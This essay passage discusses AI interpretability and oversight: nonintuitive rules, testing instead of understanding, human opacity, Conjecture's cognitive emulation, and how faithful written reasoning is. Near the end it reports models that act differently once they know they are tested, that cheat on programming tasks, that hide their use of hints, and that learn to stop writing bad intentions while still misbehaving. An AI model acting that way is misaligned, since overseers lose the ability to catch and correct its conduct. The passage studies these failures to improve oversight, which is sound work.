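Now suppose the water system ranks actions by a quantity nobody has a name for. In past records, the quantity was nearly always highest when the water was cleanest. The overseer can calculate it for any plan, so she still knows what the system will do, but she can't tell whether the quantity will keep tracking clean water during a flood. To find out, she needs to translate the quantity into terms she understands, which she couldn't do if it were an alien concept.

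A system's goal matters more than the steps it takes to reach it. If a system aims to provide clean water but schedules its pumps using unfamiliar trigonometry, its overseer can run the schedule in a simulation and check whether the water is clean. The unfamiliar method is a problem only if the schedule has side effects that the simulation leaves out, such as wearing out old pipes. Someone who understood the method might foresee them.

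The argument therefore requires that people can judge what they read, even if the model doesn't always reason as they do. Readable models often fail to meet this requirement.

### Readable rules that nobody can justify

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes two problems that people tend to confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent to inspect. It is nonintuitive if people can see the rules but can't find a sensible explanation for why they hold.

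One of their examples is a credit-scoring system that a legal scholar described in 1980. It gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for six months to about a year and a half, and 27 points for the next two years. Applicants could not get back to 39 points until they had stayed seven and a half years. Anyone can apply this rule, but it is hard to say whether it reflects something true about borrowers or an accident in the lender's data. Rudin similarly distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works.

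People usually cross this gap by intuition. Doctors could reject the asthma rule because they knew how asthma affects breathing. Selbst and Barocas ask what the doctors would have done if the rule had been about skin cancer. That rule would have seemed strange, but the doctors would have had no good reason to call it wrong.

People also come up with intuitive explanations too easily. In a well-known case, a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which makes sense because wolves live in snowy places. While writing about the case, Selbst and Barocas found that they disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and that either version would have convinced them.

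Engineers tend to keep a strange rule unless it is obviously wrong. Some legal scholars would forbid such a rule unless someone can explain it, at least when it disadvantages a protected group. Both approaches are defaults for cases that intuition can't settle, and neither helps determine whether the rule is sound.

Selbst and Barocas would instead require developers to record why they built the model as they did. The record would cover what they chose to predict, which options they rejected and why, and how the final decision uses the model's output. A lender can use the same forecast of default to turn away risky applicants or to find vulnerable people who will accept a high interest rate. The second use is predatory, and one can see this without examining the model.

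This would help with step 4. A record for the water system would show that its developers had trained it to reduce alarms, which should worry an overseer before she reads any of the network.

A model's documentation records what its developers asked for, but training can produce something else. If a network comes to pursue a goal that nobody chose, the documentation will contain no reason for it. The training data may show where the goal came from, but there is often too much of it to read. Sarkar (2022) estimates in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would need nearly four years to get through the text OpenAI used to train GPT-3. An overseer still has to examine the model itself, though documentation can help her interpret what she finds.

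### Testing instead of understanding

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often use treatments they don't understand. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) summarises his case before replying to it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing why it does. Explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, and it took clinical trials to show that the theory was false.

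London thinks that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy. Suppose that 1,000 people in a screening programme have cancer. If a black box detects 95% of the cancers and a readable model detects 92%, choosing the readable model means missing 30 more. Some members of the public seem to agree. Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury whose members were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

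People usually want interpretability for some further purpose, such as preventing discrimination or catching dangerous errors, and they might achieve that purpose more directly. For example, comparing error rates exposed the racial disparity in the Broward County rule list, and the same comparison works equally well on a black box. If each purpose has its own test, it may not matter that the model is hard to understand.

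Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate model does not automatically make patients healthier, because a doctor has to decide what to do with its output. Doctors may ignore a system they can't follow, which wastes its extra accuracy. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious regions of an image. One said that it "doesn't have to be very accurate", since the pathologist would look at the region anyway. So a less accurate model could lead to better care if doctors used it well. The experiments on apartment prices and fraud detection are a reason for caution, though, because people who saw a model's workings or explanations often did no better.

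For alignment, a more serious objection is that tests can't cover everything. A clinical trial is informative because the drug acts the same way after the trial as during it. An AI system that can tell when people are testing it might behave differently afterwards, and it may also meet situations unlike any in the tests. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem partly because it can undermine efforts to ensure that they generalise. This worry grows with the range of things a system can do.

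Regulators could respond by licensing a system only for tasks on which it has passed tests, much as they approve drugs for particular diseases. This is sensible for a program that reads X-rays, but much harder for a general assistant, which people want because it can do tasks nobody has listed. London's argument is therefore most convincing for narrow tools, where an overseer has less need to know what the system pursues.

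### People are opaque too

Hatherley and colleagues also discuss a 2019 argument by John Zerilli and co-authors. People often don't know their real motives and invent reasons afterwards without noticing. A judge who refuses bail gives reasons in court, and a higher court can review them, but nobody inspects her brain to check that she acted on them. If we accept this from judges, demanding that a machine expose its whole computation seems to be a double standard.

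Face recognition is a good example of how little people know about their own methods. *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (Phillips and Przybocki, 2020) cites research showing that people do not know which facial features they rely on to recognise someone. A system built to recognise faces the way people say they do would therefore not reason as people do.

Sarkar adds that people explain themselves well enough for most purposes. An employee who arrives late can say that his bus was cancelled and he had to walk, and his manager doesn't need to know anything about his neurons.

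But the manager knows a great deal that the employee leaves out, including what people generally want, how buses work, and that walking is slow. Similarly, we trust a judge partly because we have long experience of how people behave and go wrong. Nobody has comparable experience of a new AI system, and if thousands of courts used the same one, they would all repeat its mistakes. An overseer who asks more of the machine than of a person may therefore be applying the same standard to both, trying to reach the same level of confidence from less evidence.

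Zerilli's argument weakens the case for human-like reasoning in another way. If people are opaque even to themselves, "reason as people do" is an unclear instruction to a developer.

### Building systems that think in human steps

The company Conjecture nevertheless made human-like reasoning its main safety proposal, in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023). It wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess", without copying human neurons. Any part of the system could be a neural network or ordinary code, provided its outputs match what a person would logically do and nothing unexpected happens in the background.

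Conjecture uses "Magic" to mean any computation that works without anyone knowing how. It would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where Magic is used. It compares this to the programming language Rust, in which a programmer has to mark code as "unsafe" if it lacks the usual guarantees about memory.

The main attraction of a system that reasons as people do is that it should stay within the range of human abilities. Laws, companies and methods of supervision assume workers with roughly those abilities, so they might keep working for such a system, though they fail for one that can suddenly do something no person can. Its mistakes should also look like human mistakes, which we have practice in catching. As a test, Conjecture suggests that one should be able to replace the people in an arrangement with these systems without drastically changing how the arrangement behaves. It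 claims only that we know better when people are safe, not that they always are, and it would still have the systems supervised.

If this worked, the overseer could judge the model's reasoning at every step. Commenters on *Cognitive Emulation* mostly doubted that it would. One wrote that the post sounded like a wish rather than a research agenda, because it didn't say how to build anything. Another pointed out that AI researchers had tried something similar before deep learning, with poor results. Conjecture concedes that its path is slower and compares it to chess, where Deep Blue needed a lot of specialised human work and was still much weaker than AlphaZero.

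Some commenters argued about whether copying people would make a system easier to oversee. One objected that people are hard to interpret and persuade. Another replied that one could read and edit every connection in an artificial system, wipe its memory and run it through the same scenario thousands of times. Sarkar would doubt the value of reading the connections. Physicists know exactly how three bodies attract one another, yet they have no general formula for where the bodies will be later. Rerunning scenarios doesn't require understanding the connections, so it is useful for black boxes too.

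A deeper difficulty is that experts can't put much of what they know into words, as the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen found with soybean diseases. Conjecture accepts that much human intuition would count as Magic. A system that copied a doctor's judgement would have to include steps the doctor can't explain, or lack part of her skill.

A system that reasons in human-like steps can also have much larger effects than a person. A thousand copies running at 100 times human speed would do about 270 years of one person's work every day. An overseer could follow any single step but could not read them all.

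### A better method or a mistake

Requiring familiar reasoning would also make models less useful. Selbst and Barocas say that the value of machine learning lies largely in finding patterns beyond human intuition. Phillips and Przybocki expect systems that outperform people to give explanations that people find odd, because such systems may use new lines of analysis or search millions of faces and fingerprints at once. For example, a clinician who insisted on familiar reasoning might have changed the hospital readmission model's curve for very frequent visitors and made the model worse.

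The reply is that an overseer can't tell a better method from a mistake just by looking at it. AlphaZero's bishop move and the asthma rule both contradicted experts and had a good record behind them, but the bishop move was an improvement, while the asthma rule could have killed people.

What she should do depends on how much harm the mistakes do and on what she can test. Suppose a model contains 100 strange rules, of which 70 are improvements that each save one life and 30 are mistakes that each cause ten deaths. Keeping them all would save 70 people and kill 300, so deleting them all would be better. But if she has a test that classifies each kind correctly 90% of the time, she will keep 63 improvements and 3 mistakes, for a net gain of 33 lives. If each mistake caused only one death, keeping all 100 rules would save a net 40 lives even without a test.

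The overseer can accept foreign reasoning when she can test its conclusions without relying on it. A chess engine can play out a game, a program can check a mathematical proof, and a laboratory can analyse a water sample. She has no such test for advice on a treaty whose effects will take thirty years to appear. If she can't follow the reasoning behind the advice, she can judge it only by the system's record on other questions. The demand for familiar reasoning is most justified in cases like this, though people may reason badly in them.

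Reasoning that seems foreign can become familiar. Phillips and Przybocki suggest training a small group of specialists, with their own tools, to understand such systems and explain them to everyone else. Developers could then keep some of the strange rules, if people can learn the ideas behind them. However, the specialists would have to be right, because the public could no more easily check their explanations than check the machine itself.

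### Reasoning written in plain language

Many current language models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. An overseer can read this text without special training, and developers can get it without restricting the model's form. The text can also be part of the computation, because the model uses its earlier words as input when it produces the next ones. In a long calculation, for example, the answer may depend on numbers the model wrote several lines earlier.

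But nothing in a transformer's design makes its written reasoning state what determined the answer. The model does a lot of computation for each word, and this could settle the answer before the model writes any reasons. Written reasoning has no equivalent of the exact sum in Steerling.

Phillips and Przybocki illustrate the danger with a system that correctly labels an object as a car and explains that it is the right size and has four wheels. The system actually chose the label because the object looks like a car in its training images. Since the label is correct and the explanation is plausible, a reader would have no reason to suspect that the explanation is false. Sarkar worries that a very large model might even develop a bias towards explanations that ensure its own survival.

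Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful. They can add a hint to a question, see whether the model changes its answer to match, and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. They can also alter a sentence in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

In 2025 and 2026, developers and researchers reported mixed results from reading models' written reasoning. It often exposed misbehaviour that was harder to spot from actions alone, such as a plan to cheat on a programming task. But models also used hints without mentioning them. When developers penalised a model during training for writing down bad intentions, it could learn to stop writing them and carry on misbehaving. Many researchers therefore advise against using written reasoning as a training target. The reasoning seems more informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing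 out the steps, which is encouraging if the most dangerous plans are also complicated.

Written reasoning is thus only a partial substitute for a readable model. The method it describes looks familiar, but an overseer has to find out whether the model used it. The network that adds numbers by trigonometry posed the opposite problem, since researchers confirmed its mechanism but the method was odd. A written plan to deceive the overseer is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model has no such plan.

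### What has become of the proposals

No language model built for interpretability is close to the frontier. The sparse models are tiny and take a lot of compute for what they can do, and the base version of Steerling-8B is only slightly better than LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Larger models will also be harder to explain. Sarkar points out that people can take in only so much information, so an explanation of a given length has to leave out more as the model grows.

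Frontier developers therefore rely on tests, written reasoning and post hoc study of their models' internals. This approach is closest to London's position, although developers may have adopted it because they had no readable alternative.

The medical debate has become more specific. In a 2025 review of the arguments, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, accept that a readable model may sometimes be less accurate and want people to face that trade-off openly instead of relying on post hoc explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues instead that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions.

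Selbst and Barocas's proposal has had some success in law, since the European Union's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to document their main design choices and the reasons for them. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli considers what a good explanation should contain and concentrates on explanations that help people assess whether an automated decision is justified. Such explanations would be more useful to a refused loan applicant than to someone who needs to know what a system will do next year.

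Conjecture's website describes cognitive emulation in more practical terms than the original post did. Developers would train language models for specific, predictable tasks, use them sparingly among other components, and automate existing workflows before attempting harder ones. A person could then inspect what passes from one component to the next, much as they can inspect the scores in a concept bottleneck. However, each language model would still be a black box, and being part of such a workflow would not make it reason as a person does.
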